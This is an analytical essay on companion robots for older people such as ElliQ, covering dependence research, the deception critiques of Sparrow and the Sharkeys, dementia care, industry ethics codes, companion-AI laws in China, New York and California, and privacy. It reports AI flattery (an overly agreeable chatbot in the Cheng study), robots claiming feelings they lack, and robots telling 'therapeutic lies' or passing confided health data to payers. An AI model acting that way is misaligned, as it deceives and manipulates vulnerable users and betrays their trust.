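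The main research on heavy use concerns chatbots. Berlinger and colleagues warn about overdependence, citing two studies from March 2025, both by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. In the four-week trial of typed and spoken conversation described earlier, Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use in nearly 1,000 adults. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to end the trial lonelier and more dependent, and to socialise less. The researchers assigned the style of conversation at random but not the amount of use, so lonelier people may have chosen to talk to it more.

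Phang and colleagues searched more than three million ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotional engagement. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of those signs. If the same pattern holds for robots, a trial with 35 people in each group could include only one or two people with a problem, and the average could look healthy.

A third study, by Cheng and colleagues in *Science* in 2026, found that people who discussed a personal conflict with an overly agreeable chatbot became less willing to repair the relationship, yet trusted the chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. If the widow has fallen out with her sister, a robot that always takes her side could similarly increase her reliance on it.

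None of these studies focused on older people, and the average age in Fang and colleagues' trial was about 40. Berlinger and colleagues write that long-term datasets on older adults' use of AI tools do not yet exist. The home studies with older people suggest that losing interest may be more common than dependence. In Hong Kong, for example, average use of the robot KaKa fell by about three-quarters in six weeks. But a few people could still be dependent on the robot even when average use falls.

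### The argument that robot care rests on deception

Sparrow and Sparrow object to companion robots even when their owners are happy with them. Their argument has four steps:

1. A robot cannot care about anyone. Caring includes responses, such as tears at a friend's suffering, that make sense only in a creature that can itself suffer and die.
2. Someone who feels cared for by a robot must therefore believe something false about it, whether consciously or not.
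3. People want to be loved, and believing that they are loved is not enough. A false belief leaves this want unmet, however pleasant it feels.
4. Anyone who sets out to create that belief harms the person and treats her as an object to be managed, even if the aim is to make her happy.

They compare robot care to a machine that could give someone the experience of a much better life. They think most people would refuse to swap their real lives for it.

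They also argue that older people need recognition, and this argument does not depend on anyone being fooled. Suppose a cleaner asks the widow where she would like her armchair and then moves it there. Another person has treated her wishes as important. A robot could put the chair in the same place, but then nobody would have shown her that respect. Sparrow (2015) develops this point in *Robots in aged care*, arguing that respect and recognition are part of a good life in old age and that robots cannot provide them, however content people feel.

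The 2006 paper is partly out of date. It states that no existing robot could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours, but people have now lived with talking robots for a year or more. The paper's moral argument does not depend on robots being dull, however, and if that argument is right, a more convincing robot is worse.

Amanda and Noel Sharkey take a more moderate view in *Granny and the robots*. They list six concerns about robots in the care of older people: less human contact; feeling like an object and losing control; loss of privacy; loss of liberty; deception and infantilisation; and deciding when an older person should control the robot. They think the benefits could outweigh these risks if the robots are designed and used carefully.

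The Sharkeys worry that robots could reduce human contact, partly because relatives might use them as an excuse to stay away, saying "Don't worry about Granny, she's got the robot to talk to". Another concern is infantilisation, in which others come to see the owner as a child. Critics of doll therapy for dementia say it encourages carers to treat people as if they were in a second childhood, and the Sharkeys think robot toys could do the same. Hyodol, a doll with a child's voice, seems especially open to this criticism.

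### Two replies

Many users know that they have a machine. Worrell calls ElliQ "my robot", and the blogger calls it a robot companion. The Sharkeys suggest that people may willingly suspend disbelief, as they do at the theatre. They also cite research by Turkle and colleagues in which children still saw two robots as possible friends after researchers showed them how the robots worked.

Sparrow and Sparrow anticipated this reply by including unconscious beliefs, but this makes the second step very hard to test, because any comfort could count as proof of a hidden delusion. People cry at films without believing, even unconsciously, that the characters are real. Unlike a film, a robot answers its owner personally and may tell her it missed her. She can enjoy hearing this without believing it, but the robot has still told her something false.

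The other reply is that comfort is valuable in itself. Sparrow and Sparrow accept that it is better to be happy than sad if nothing else changes. Some benefits also involve no pretence. The Sharkeys describe an 84-year-old man who talked much more to his children after he got an AIBO robot dog, because it gave them a shared subject. However, they warn that comfort looks more impressive when the alternative is bleak. Someone in solitary confinement would benefit from a robot, but far more from friendly company.

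The deception argument therefore seems weak against all companion robots but much stronger against particular things they say. Neither reply refutes the recognition argument, but that argument shows only that a robot is not enough. It becomes an objection to giving someone a robot when the robot replaces a visitor.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics*, focus on what happens to users rather than what designers intend. They worry that a robot's appearance and behaviour lead people to overestimate what it can do and so to trust it too much. If an emotion-sensing robot tells the widow, "You sound sad, and I'm worried about you", it may well have misjudged her mood, and its claim to be worried is untrue however good the sensing is. It could instead ask whether she would like some company. Designers can set an emotional boundary like this to limit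 how intimate the robot becomes, what feelings it claims to have and how much reliance it encourages.

### What older people say

Sparrow and Sparrow propose settling the matter with a deliberative poll of older people. A representative group would hear from both roboticists and critics, consider real alternatives such as shorter visits from a human carer, and then vote. Sparrow and Sparrow expect the group to reject most proposed care robots. The available surveys and interviews are much less thorough than such a poll.

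Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, analysed survey answers from 825 American adults with an average age of 64. Respondents saw pictures of ElliQ and a similar device and answered two questions.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| If you were lonely, would a talking artificial companion make you feel less lonely? | Definitely not 25%, probably not 43%, probably 28%, definitely 3% |
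| If you had dementia, how comfortable would you be with your main carer letting you believe it was human? | Very uncomfortable 44%, somewhat uncomfortable 26%, somewhat comfortable 22%, very comfortable 9% |

Older respondents were more doubtful that a robot would help. Each extra year of age lowered the odds of a more favourable answer by about 2%, so the odds for an 80-year-old were about a third lower than for a 60-year-old. Women were less comfortable than men with the deception, and people confident with computers were more comfortable with it.

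These are predictions by people who mostly had no such robot, made in June 2020, when the devices were much worse at conversation. The sample was about 95% white and highly educated, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The results are good evidence that many people would not want a companion robot by default. But almost a third thought one would help, which would be enough to justify offering robots to people who ask for them.

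Coghlan and colleagues interviewed 16 people aged 65 to 89 who lived alone in an Australian city. Each watched one-minute videos of a small toy-like vehicle called Vector, a furry robot dog called Biscuit, and ElliQ. People's feelings about human company seemed to shape their reactions. Beth, who was very lonely, liked that ElliQ "breaks the silence of the day". Stephanie, who was less sociable, did not want anything like another person in the house.

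Several participants found the robots patronising. Vector's cute voice reminded Stephanie of a child's toy, and she pointed out that its owner would be an adult. Others admired Biscuit. After watching the dog for about a minute, Louise said it had "more compassion" than the other two, which gives some support to the claim that people attribute feelings to robots without much thought.

Gwen objected to Biscuit for a different reason. She had always disliked making small talk and pretending to be happy, and she felt that the dog would require her to pretend. Her objection came from knowing that it was a machine, so telling her this more clearly would not have helped.

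Carmen feared that a visitor might find her talking to a robot and decide it was time for her to move out of her home. Others thought a helpful robot would make them lazy or, as Lisa put it, "shrink our brain". People can develop this practical form of dependence without feeling any affection for the machine.

Sarah had mixed reactions to the robots. She thought ElliQ was fantastic and would have bought one, but she did not want to hand over control to it. She found the robot dog condescending at first, but later decided it might help people in care homes to connect.

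The videos were promotional or favourable. Everyone saw the robots in the same order, so Biscuit may have benefited from following two robots that talked. With 16 people, the study can show the range of opinion but not how common each view is.

### Dementia

The reply that users know the robot is a machine is much weaker when the user has dementia. She may know this in the morning and forget it by the afternoon, or believe the robot's voice is her daughter's.

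Human carers already deceive people with dementia, sometimes out of kindness. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) describes "therapeutic lies" that carers may tell to relieve stress, avoid aggression or make it easier to give medicine. For example, if a woman asks where her dead mother is, a carer might say her mother is coming tomorrow. The paper notes that better language models make it more feasible for robots to tell such lies.

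A good carer who tells such a lie knows the woman, watches how she reacts and can answer to her family for it. A robot would first have to judge correctly that she is distressed, and that she is confused rather than, say, talking about a dream. If it misjudged a woman who had misspoken, it could confuse her by telling her that her mother was alive.

Always telling the truth can also be cruel. A woman who learns every afternoon that her mother is dead may grieve each time. A robot could often avoid both lying and telling her the painful fact by asking what her mother was like. According to Berlinger and colleagues, ElliQ reminds users that it is a robot, especially if it detects confusion. That seems right for someone who has briefly lost track, but frequent reminders might upset someone who can no longer retain them.

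This problem is less serious with robot pets because they don't speak. A woman who strokes PARO and thinks it is alive is mistaken, but nobody has to lie to her to keep her calm. Her family may still disagree about whether to correct her.

In a survey by Berridge and colleagues, about 70% of respondents disliked the idea of being allowed to think the companion was human, while 31% were comfortable with it. Because people differ so much, asking each person seems better than applying a single rule. A doctor or relative could ask someone with early dementia whether she would prefer honesty or the illusion, and record her answer. But she might choose honesty now and be happier later with the illusion, and her family would then have to decide whether her earlier wish still binds them.

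### The rules ElliQ's makers set themselves

In August 2026, the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, published a preprint by Berlinger and colleagues that reproduces Intuition Robotics' code of ethics and interprets each principle. The company's founder drafted the original principles in 2016, before the product existed. The team has revised them as problems arose, and in 2026 it added a principle on users' wellbeing.

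The preprint gives a rare view of how a robot company reasons, but it analyses documents and is not an audit. A second document, which sets out ElliQ's character and what it would refuse to say or do, has not been published. The table shows how far outsiders could check the main promises.

| Promise in the code | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| The robot never presents itself as human | Ask it, in different ways and after months of use |
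| It is open about what it can and cannot do | Compare its answers with test results, which for mood tracking the company would have to publish |
| It limits how often it approaches the user each day | Count the approaches, though without a published limit there is nothing to compare them with |
| It creates opportunities for contact with other people | Record calls and visits before and after it arrives |
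| It never uses the relationship to sell products or services | Look for offers in its conversations |

The promise not to pretend to be human is the easiest to test, but it covers little of what this section has described. A robot can remind its owner daily that it is a machine and still offer hugs and hearts. Berlinger and colleagues argue that authenticity should mean more than admitting to being a robot while imitating human emotion, but the published code does not specify which feelings ElliQ may claim to have.

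The rule against overdependence also has a gap, because it limits only the robot's approaches to the user. Someone could call on ElliQ 60 times a day without breaching it. An automatic cut-off could be unkind to a person with nobody else to talk to, but the robot could mention how often the person calls on it and suggest phoning a friend. The points system instead encourages time alone with the robot, at least when it rewards solitary games.

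The company says ElliQ offers companionship free of commercial interests. It may well keep its promise not to sell extras, but it charges a monthly subscription, so it earns more the longer people keep the robot. This gives it a reason to make users attached, whatever its staff intend. The preprint itself concludes that companion robots should limit how much time people spend interacting with them. The company could support its claim by publishing how many users show signs of dependence and whether users start calling friends and relatives more often.

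### When the robot goes away

A company can end a relationship that its customers want to keep. In March 2019, Jibo, a talking tabletop robot, told its owners that its servers would soon shut down and that it had enjoyed their time together. In December 2024, the American company Embodied announced it was closing after a funding round fell through. Its children's robot, Moxie, needed the company's servers to hold a conversation, so parents had to explain to their children why it would stop talking. Embodied later released software that let owners with some technical skill run Moxie from a home computer.

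Vector's maker stopped production for financial reasons during Coghlan and colleagues' study. A robot that works without servers can outlast its maker, but it still needs spare parts. After Sony stopped repairing its original AIBO dogs in 2014, a Buddhist temple in Japan began holding funerals for them.

An update can also change a robot's character overnight. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, many users complained that their companion had become cold or was no longer the same person. ElliQ gets a software update every three to four weeks. Most updates are probably harmless, but an owner who preferred the way the robot used to talk cannot go back to it.

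When a company shuts down a companion robot, the owner loses its companionship, the routines built around it and perhaps years of stories she told it. A widow who has got used to saying good night to the robot may feel alone in the house again. Researchers don't know how badly this affects older people, because they seldom follow up months after a trial ends and the robots are collected. A public agency that gives out robots could reduce the harm by requiring the company to give several months' notice of a shutdown, provide a copy of the user's memoirs and, where possible, leave a basic version that works offline.

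### Laws on artificial companions

China has the most detailed rules. Five government bodies issued interim measures on "human-like interaction services" in April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). They cover AI that imitates a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, including companionship. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises them in English, and City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates the full text into Japanese.

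The measures prohibit excessive flattery that induces emotional dependence and damages a user's real relationships. Companies may not aim to replace social contact, and they must be able to warn of overdependence and guide users on emotional boundaries. They must also tell users that they are dealing with AI, repeat this prominently to anyone who shows signs of dependence, and give a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.

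That last rule suits a teenager on a chat app better than a widow with a robot, because forty-five short exchanges spread over a day would never trigger it. The requirement to let users leave easily is more useful for a proactive robot, because the service must stop when a user asks by voice and may not keep talking to hold the user's attention.

The measures do not mention robots. The draft, published in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), covered "products or services", but the final text refers only to services. This probably does not exempt robots, since a talking robot provides a service through a machine. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, gives a lifelike companion robot for older people as an example of a product that several sets of rules cover at once. PARO would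 probably fall outside the measures because it imitates a seal rather than a person.

For older users, the measures encourage companionship services but require companies to give guidance on healthy use, display risks clearly and respond promptly to requests for help. The draft would also have banned services that imitate an older user's relatives, according to Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*. The final text bans virtual relatives only for minors, so companies may still offer older users a robot that imitates a grandchild.

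The measures require the company to intervene and contact a user's guardian or emergency contact if she clearly shows that she is about to harm herself. But ElliQ's code of ethics allows the robot to share data only with the user's explicit permission, with no exception for emergencies.

Fines reach only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone's health has suffered, but regulators can also order a company to stop the service. 董 和 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures for identifying vulnerable people by a single standard and propose also considering mental condition. This would help distinguish a healthy 70-year-old from one with dementia.

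New York and California both passed laws on artificial companions in 2025. The table compares them, as enacted, with China's measures.

| | China | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | July 2026 | November 2025 | January 2026 |
| Telling users it is AI | Always, with a reminder after every two hours of continuous use | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours of continuous use | When a reasonable person might think it human; every three hours for minors |
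| Suicidal thoughts | Intervene and call the emergency contact if danger is clear | Detect them and refer the user to crisis services | The same, with the procedure published |
| Rules specific to older users | Guidance, warnings and prompt help | None | None |
| Penalties | Fines and suspension of the service | Up to $15,000 a day, sought by the attorney general | Users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

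New York's definition fits ElliQ closely. It covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters, and it mentions emotion-recognition algorithms. It does not exempt systems with a body. California's law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts stand-alone voice assistants only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses, so it probably covers talking companion robots.

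All three laws rely heavily on telling people that they are talking to a machine. 段 and colleagues expect this to make emotional dependence much less likely, but the evidence above gives reason to doubt it. The blogger never mistook ElliQ for a person, yet was confiding in it within a month. A reminder can correct a false belief, but the blogger's attachment grew from greetings, conversation and having someone to talk to at any hour.

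## Privacy in a home with an emotion-sensing robot

An older adult may know that her robot is a machine without knowing who can read what she tells it. Suppose a widow tells her ElliQ robot at breakfast that she didn't bother to cook last night. Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, has published enough to trace where that remark could go, mainly in its *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025) and its marketing to health plans.

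1. The microphone picks up the remark, and perhaps whatever a visitor is saying. A ring of light shows that the microphone is on.
2. Software transcribes the words and works out a reply. It may also use them to update estimates of her mood and of how well she manages everyday tasks such as making meals.
3. The company may store text, audio or video of the conversation on cloud servers that other firms run. It keeps personal information for at least six years after a customer stops using ElliQ, unless she tells customer support that she withdraws her consent.
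4. The company may use the conversation to improve its product. Contractors that host or analyse data can see as much as their work requires.
5. Her daughter can use a caregiver app to monitor how her mother uses the robot, set goals and receive updates, according to a press release from Intuition Robotics.
6. Staff at her health plan can check a dashboard with real-time reports on members' wellbeing, which the company advertises in Intuition Robotics' *Turning trusted relationships into better health support*.
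7. Medicaid may receive a score for her independence, as described earlier.

Intuition Robotics' documents allow this route, but that doesn't show that every remark follows it. The company says on its website that it shares information with relatives or carers only if the user explicitly tells ElliQ to.

Its documents are not fully consistent, however. The website's FAQ says that only ElliQ has access to the information it collects, and that the cameras do not record the user. The privacy policy lists several kinds of recipient and says the company may collect video. It also allows the company to give health information to a relative involved in someone's care without that person's prior authorisation, and to share data without notice in an emergency. The code of ethics that Berlinger and colleagues reproduce says data will be shared only with "explicit and specific permission".

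The documents also differ on HIPAA, the US medical privacy law that covers health providers, insurers and their contractors. The company describes itself as "HIPAA compliant" on its website. According to its privacy policy, the law does not apply to ElliQ, but the company tries to follow the law's rules. HIPAA may well apply when a health plan supplies the robot and the company handles data for the plan, so two owners of the same device could have different legal rights.

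### Three kinds of privacy

Informational privacy is control over one's data. The widow has it if she knows the company has stored her remark, can find out who has seen it, and can have it deleted.

Contextual privacy means respect for the norms of a private space. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that people share information with expectations that depend on the setting. A patient expects her doctor to discuss her symptoms with a specialist but not with her employer. The widow made her remark in her kitchen, to a robot presented as a companion. Using the remark in a Medicaid assessment would take it out of that setting, even if she once agreed to a policy that allowed this.

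Decisional privacy is the power to refuse, pause or mute the device. An older woman living with the robot loses some of it if she can't stop the robot from asking about dinner, or if she stops mentioning skipped meals because a nurse might ring. This can happen even if nobody outside the house sees her data.

### Why a guess about mood is more sensitive than the remark

The widow chose to mention her cooking, but she did not choose to disclose her mood, and she may not know that software has estimated it. The estimate may be wrong, as earlier sections explained, and she can't correct a guess she has never seen. When she tells someone about her day, she usually gives the context. She might say that she skipped dinner because she had a large lunch with her sister, but someone looking at a falling line on a chart would not know that.

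The robot's estimates also reveal more as they accumulate. One skipped dinner means little, but several months of data might suggest depression or early dementia before the person has told anyone or noticed it.

Sensor data can be revealing even without recorded speech. In *More than just friends*, Randall, Bennett and colleagues (2019) lent the robot seal PARO for four weeks to ten women aged 56 to 67 who had clinical depression. The robot wore a collar that measured light, sound levels and movement, and the women wore activity trackers. A related analysis used these data to predict changes in the women's depression with about 74% accuracy. That figure is very uncertain with only ten participants, but few people would expect a collar that cannot record speech to reveal anything about their mental health.

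A robot's inferences about emotion can sometimes protect privacy. A weekly mood score reveals less to a nurse than a recording of a widow crying about her husband. The score protects her privacy if it replaces the recording, but it adds a risk if the company keeps both.

### Feeling watched and being recorded

People's sense of being watched is a poor guide to what a device collects. Only one of the women in Randall and colleagues' study said she was even somewhat aware of the sensors gathering data. The women mostly noticed the collar when its batteries needed changing.

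Randall and colleagues point out that a robot's social presence may obscure who receives its data. They add that this could make the sensors particularly useful, because patients might not try to hide their behaviour. A clinician would then get a more accurate picture, but a patient might object to being observed without realising who receives the data.

The women's views on sharing changed during the study. Beforehand, seven of the ten were willing to share sensor data with medical staff and family, but only two with a company that develops robots. Six were concerned about privacy or hacking. All seven women who attended the final discussions were happy for their therapists to have the data. Five would share data with developers to improve the robot. Four wanted their families to have the information and two did not.

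A month with the robot may have made the women more trusting. But the three who missed the final discussions may have felt differently, and Randall and colleagues note that people with depression often become hard to reach when their depression worsens. The women's preferences fit the idea of contextual privacy, since the two who did not want their families to have the information were happy for a therapist to see it.

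A robot that turns towards someone as she undresses may feel invasive even if its camera only detects motion and stores nothing. Turning the robot to face the wall may be enough to ease her discomfort, whereas stopping a hidden data flow requires changes to the software or the company's practices.

People's worries do not closely follow the data either. For *Is it always watching?*, Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 Americans, average age 46, who all owned a smart home device and had used an AI chatbot. The researchers described a robot that combined the features of five models on sale, and asked about buying it for different people and purposes.

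About half of the participants worried about the robot collecting audio and video, but only a few mentioned what a company might infer. One of them had looked at Google's data about her and found information she had never directly given the company. Others disliked data collection but considered it inevitable. People who have given up on privacy may report little concern in a survey even if they don't approve of the data collection.

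Most participants were comfortable buying such a robot for an elderly relative. One man liked the idea of a "watchdog" that would monitor his mother and notify the family if anything happened to her. But Bell and colleagues warn that their participants were mostly imagining a robot for their parents, who might feel differently.

### An experiment on permission

*Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* reports an experiment on what makes it seem acceptable for a robot to share personal information. With funding from Honda's research institute in Europe, the researchers showed four two-minute videos to 200 adults recruited online. Most lived in the United Kingdom, and their average age was 43.5.

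Each video showed a person, a human coach and an on-screen robot that had analysed data from the person's activity tracker. The robot told the coach about some exercise and also about a "date night" that might have involved intimate activity. The researchers varied three things:

- Transparency: the robot either explained what it had inferred or only named the kinds of data it had collected.
- Control: the robot either asked beforehand whether it could share all, some or none of the information, or did not ask.
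- Proactivity: the robot either volunteered information during the session or waited for the coach to ask.

Participants saw four of the eight possible combinations. They rated, from 1 to 7, how appropriately the robot handled privacy and how much they trusted it.

| Explained its inferences | Asked permission | Volunteered information | Privacy rating | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 2.77 | 3.96 |
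| Yes | No | No | 2.94 | 4.10 |
| No | Yes | No | 4.17 | 4.46 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.75 | 4.81 |

On average across the rows, asking permission raised the privacy rating by about 1.6 points and trust by about 0.6. When the robot didn't ask permission, explaining the inferences made no clear difference.

The four combinations of features chosen for the experiment limit what it can show. The robots that asked permission had either both of the other features or neither, while the robots that did not ask had exactly one. This pattern could have affected the ratings, though it is unlikely to explain a gap of 1.6 points. It does prevent the researchers from isolating the smaller effects of transparency and proactivity, so the result is not evidence that proactive robots raise no privacy concerns.

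In the videos where the robot asked permission, the person approved everything, so the coach learned much the same information in all four versions. People still judged the disclosure much less harshly when the robot had asked. Asking permission can make the same data sharing more acceptable, but a company that expects nearly everyone to say yes could also use it to improve its ratings without collecting or sharing any less.

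Participants imagined themselves in a coaching session, and few were as old as the typical ElliQ user. Living with a robot for a year might change how they feel about either the disclosures or the constant questions.

### When a health plan pays

ElliQ began as a companion but now also performs health checks. Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ in Washington* reports that the robot can warn clinicians about changes in behaviour and give users two short screening questionnaires, the PHQ-2 for depression and the GAD-2 for anxiety.

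The PHQ-2 screens for depression with two questions about how often, in the past two weeks, a person has had little interest in doing things and has felt down. Each answer scores 0 to 3, and a total of 3 or more usually leads to a fuller assessment. The GAD-2 works similarly for anxiety. Neither requires emotion recognition, and researchers have tested both far more thoroughly than any companion robot's mood tracking.

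Intuition Robotics says that ElliQ guides people through these questions in natural conversation. A patient who fills in a form at a clinic knows that her answers will go into a medical record, but if a robot that has just told the widow a joke asks whether she has been feeling down, she may think it is being friendly. The company's marketing material also lists "communication cues" among the insights available to healthcare organisations, and she could provide those without answering any questions.

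Public programmes and insurers increasingly pay for Intuition Robotics' robot, ElliQ. Washington State's Medicaid programme covers it for eligible people who have a case manager, and the company's *Check your eligibility now* says they do not need to provide billing details. The company also works with private plans, including ones that manage publicly funded care. Its chief executive, Dor Skuler, told Fierce Healthcare that the company used to measure how ElliQ benefited its users, but has had to start showing what health plans and other payers gain.

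Health plans have their own reasons to buy ElliQ. Its maker says the robot can help them with HEDIS and CAHPS, two sets of measures that compare the quality of American health plans. Better results can bring Medicare plans higher ratings and bonus payments. Early treatment can also prevent expensive hospital stays, which benefits patients too.

#### The company's case

The company argues that payers and users largely want the same thing. Skuler told Fierce Healthcare that even one extra year of independence at home would improve someone's quality of life and save the state money. Without public funding, many people on low incomes could not afford the robot. Washington has set no limit on how many eligible people can have one.

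Regular conversation may also reveal problems that an occasional appointment would miss. Oitzman and Demaitre report Skuler's view that patients often hesitate to tell doctors about their difficulties but trust ElliQ enough to mention them. Some clinicians who work with people with depression hope for a similar benefit. One told Randall and colleagues that patients often say what they think staff want to hear, and that more data could help patients take part in their own treatment.

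While developing ElliQ, the company's staff also discussed this conflict of interest, which they called a question of "the AI's loyalty", including whether a relative who pays for the robot should have a claim on its data. They decided that the user should control the data. Berlinger and colleagues, two of whom work for the company, accordingly distinguish companion robots from surveillance devices and recommend that robots get permission before they monitor someone's health.

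#### Where interests can diverge

The argument works best when the user and the payer want the same outcome, but sometimes they won't. Suppose the widow's independence score rises because she talks cheerfully about shopping. A programme could use the higher score as a reason to pay for fewer hours of help. If her score falls, her daughter or case manager might press her to move into a care home. No published evidence shows that Washington uses ElliQ's scores in either way.

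Trust makes this conflict more serious. Skuler describes the trust that lets a user confide in ElliQ as a health benefit, and the marketing to health plans says the robot's effects are "built on deep trust". The widow might tell the robot about a fall she has kept from her doctor. If her health plan then finds out, she may get useful treatment, but she has lost control over who knows.

Asking permission protects a user only if she can refuse without losing much. A good test would be whether a Medicaid user can turn off every health report and keep the robot. The company could also show her each score and alert before anyone else sees it, so she could correct mistakes or decide not to send it. Without these controls, the robot partly serves the payer's interests on health matters, and the company should tell her so when the robot arrives.

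It is also too early to say how much these functions help. In October, the Texas medical university UTMB (2026) was still recruiting older people for a study of how ElliQ could help them manage their health at home.

### Visitors, relatives and fading memory

Visitors have usually not agreed to let the robot collect data about them. If a widow's sister talks about her divorce over coffee, the robot's microphone may pick it up, and the widow cannot consent on her sister's behalf. One participant in Bell and colleagues' study wondered how much privacy he would give up just by being near the robot.

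ElliQ's code of ethics requires the robot to notice when other people are present and not to discuss its user's medication in front of guests. This does not protect the guests' own secrets from the company. Paid carers have even less choice than friends about being near the robot, because they could lose their jobs if they refused to enter the room. A household could reduce the problem by muting the robot when someone arrives, or at least telling people that it is there.

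Family monitoring is harder to avoid, because the person watching is often the one who set up the robot. A daughter who sees in the app that her mother has hardly spoken to ElliQ all day may ring and discover that her mother is ill. But if she rings after every quiet day, her mother might start chatting to the robot just to make her activity look normal. The daughter would then get less accurate information, and her mother would lose some control over her own time.

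The widow should at least be able to see exactly what her daughter sees. She could also choose which items to share, for example missed medicine but not her mood.

#### Consent as memory declines

Consent can become out of date when someone's memory declines. Under ElliQ's privacy policy, using the robot counts as consent. Substantial changes take effect seven days after the company announces them on its website or by email, and continuing to use ElliQ counts as accepting them. Even a healthy customer may miss such a notice. If a user no longer remembers that the robot stores what she says, her continued use is not evidence that she agrees.

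The policy also generally lets anyone with legal authority to make health decisions for the user be treated as the user herself, which families may not expect. If the widow's daughter gained that authority, she might be able to request her mother's conversations about her health, even if her mother had refused for years to share them with her.

According to the website, ElliQ is not designed for people with severe cognitive impairment, but many people gradually develop such impairment after they get the robot. If the person chooses early on what the robot may report and to whom, as suggested earlier, she could also list subjects to keep private even from those people. Someone independent could review the arrangement once a year.

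Someone who can no longer understand cloud storage may still be able to decide whether she wants a camera in her bedroom. If she covers it or keeps asking who is watching, her family should treat that as a refusal, even if she signed a consent form when she was well. Her family might reasonably make an exception for a serious danger, such as wandering outside at night, but a door sensor would be less intrusive than a camera for that purpose.

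### When security fails

Home robots have already exposed people's private lives. In December 2022, Eileen Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* that workers had posted images from iRobot's robot vacuum cleaners in online groups. The workers were labelling the images to train software, which is a routine process. One picture showed a woman on the toilet. The images came from test machines, and iRobot said that the people using them had agreed to share data.

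Outsiders have also gained access to home robots. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in October 2024 that hackers had taken control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American homes and shouted racist abuse through the speakers.

A companion robot could reveal more about its owner than a vacuum cleaner could. Someone with months of a widow's conversations would know when she is alone, which relatives she worries about and how to sound like someone she trusts. One participant in Bell and colleagues' study was particularly concerned about older people being swindled.

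Intuition Robotics says it uses industry-standard protections but cannot guarantee against unauthorised access. It aims to fix critical security flaws within 30 days, medium to serious ones within 90 and minor ones within 180. A month is a long time to leave a critical flaw in a home device with a microphone, although the company may work faster in practice.

### After death or bankruptcy

After its owner dies, a robot may still hold secrets she never told her family. *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026) reports that Clara Xie, a doctoral student in Canada, says we don't know what should happen to companion robots and their data after an owner's death, and is asking older people for their views.

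ElliQ's privacy policy has no separate rule for a customer who dies. If her death counts as the end of her use, the company would keep her personal information for at least six more years. Her children might treasure the memoirs she recorded with the robot but be hurt by what she said about them on a bad evening. She could decide in advance who receives the memoirs and ask the company to delete everything else. The robot could offer her that choice when she starts recording.

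Intuition Robotics may also fail or be sold. Under the policy, if another company acquires it or nearly all of its assets, customers' personal data would be among the assets transferred. The company promises to tell customers about the sale and any choices they may have.

Customer data can pass to a new owner when a company is sold, as happened with 23andMe, an American genetic-testing company. In June 2025, after 23andMe had filed for bankruptcy, a court approved its sale to TTAM Research Institute for $305 million. Customers kept the option to delete their data.

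An option to delete data helps only customers who hear about the sale and can act on it, and someone with dementia might do neither. US bankruptcy law adds safeguards mainly when a company has promised not to transfer personal data, but ElliQ's policy allows such transfers. A public agency that pays for thousands of robots has more bargaining power than any one customer. It could require the company to delete users' data before a sale unless those users agree to the data transfer.

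### Which remedies would help most

Processing data on the robot reduces what the company could lose, sell or be ordered to give to a court. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend this for robots in aged care. The software that estimates emotion from a face or voice can be fairly small, so a robot could run it locally and discard the recording. Fluent conversation usually requires a larger model running on a company's servers, though smaller models are improving. Local processing does not help if the robot then sends the emotion estimate to a health plan.

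Keeping data only briefly limits the damage from a breach or bankruptcy, but it conflicts with companies' claims that their robots can remember what someone said last month and detect changes from her usual behaviour. A company could delete the audio within minutes and the transcript within days, and keep only a list of memories that the user can read and edit. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues suggest storing summaries instead of raw data. Mood summaries also need short retention limits, since three months of low mood scores may be more sensitive than any single recording.

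Some of Bell and colleagues' participants wanted a light or sound whenever the robot collected data. Such a signal helps people know when the device is active, but it does not show what the software has inferred or who will see it. People might also overlook a small light, since most of the women in Randall and colleagues' study did not notice the sensors or did not care about them. The coaching experiment also suggests that information without control does little to make people comfortable.

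With a physical off switch, the owner does not need to trust the company. A shutter over the camera and a button that disconnects the microphone would also protect visitors. One of Bell and colleagues' participants asked for a "kill switch" that would stop all recording. ElliQ has a small power button on the back of its base, which the user holds for a few seconds, and a separate button for the tablet. This could be awkward for someone with arthritis, and according to the website, users do not need to turn the robot off.

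Switching the robot off also has drawbacks. The owner may forget to turn it back on and miss a reminder or the chance to call for help. If her daughter's app shows that the robot is inactive, turning it off also tells her daughter something. The owner needs to be able to switch it off for an afternoon without someone ringing to ask why.

Repeated consent suits decisions about sharing better than decisions about sensing, because nobody wants to approve every sentence that a microphone picks up. The robot could ask an older woman whether it may tell the nurse that she has slept badly this week, and read her the message first. In the coaching experiment, 99 of the 200 participants wanted the robot to ask only beforehand, when they were alone with it, and 100 wanted it to ask both then and during the session. Only one wanted it to ask solely in front of the coach, perhaps because the question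 itself can reveal that there is something to hide.

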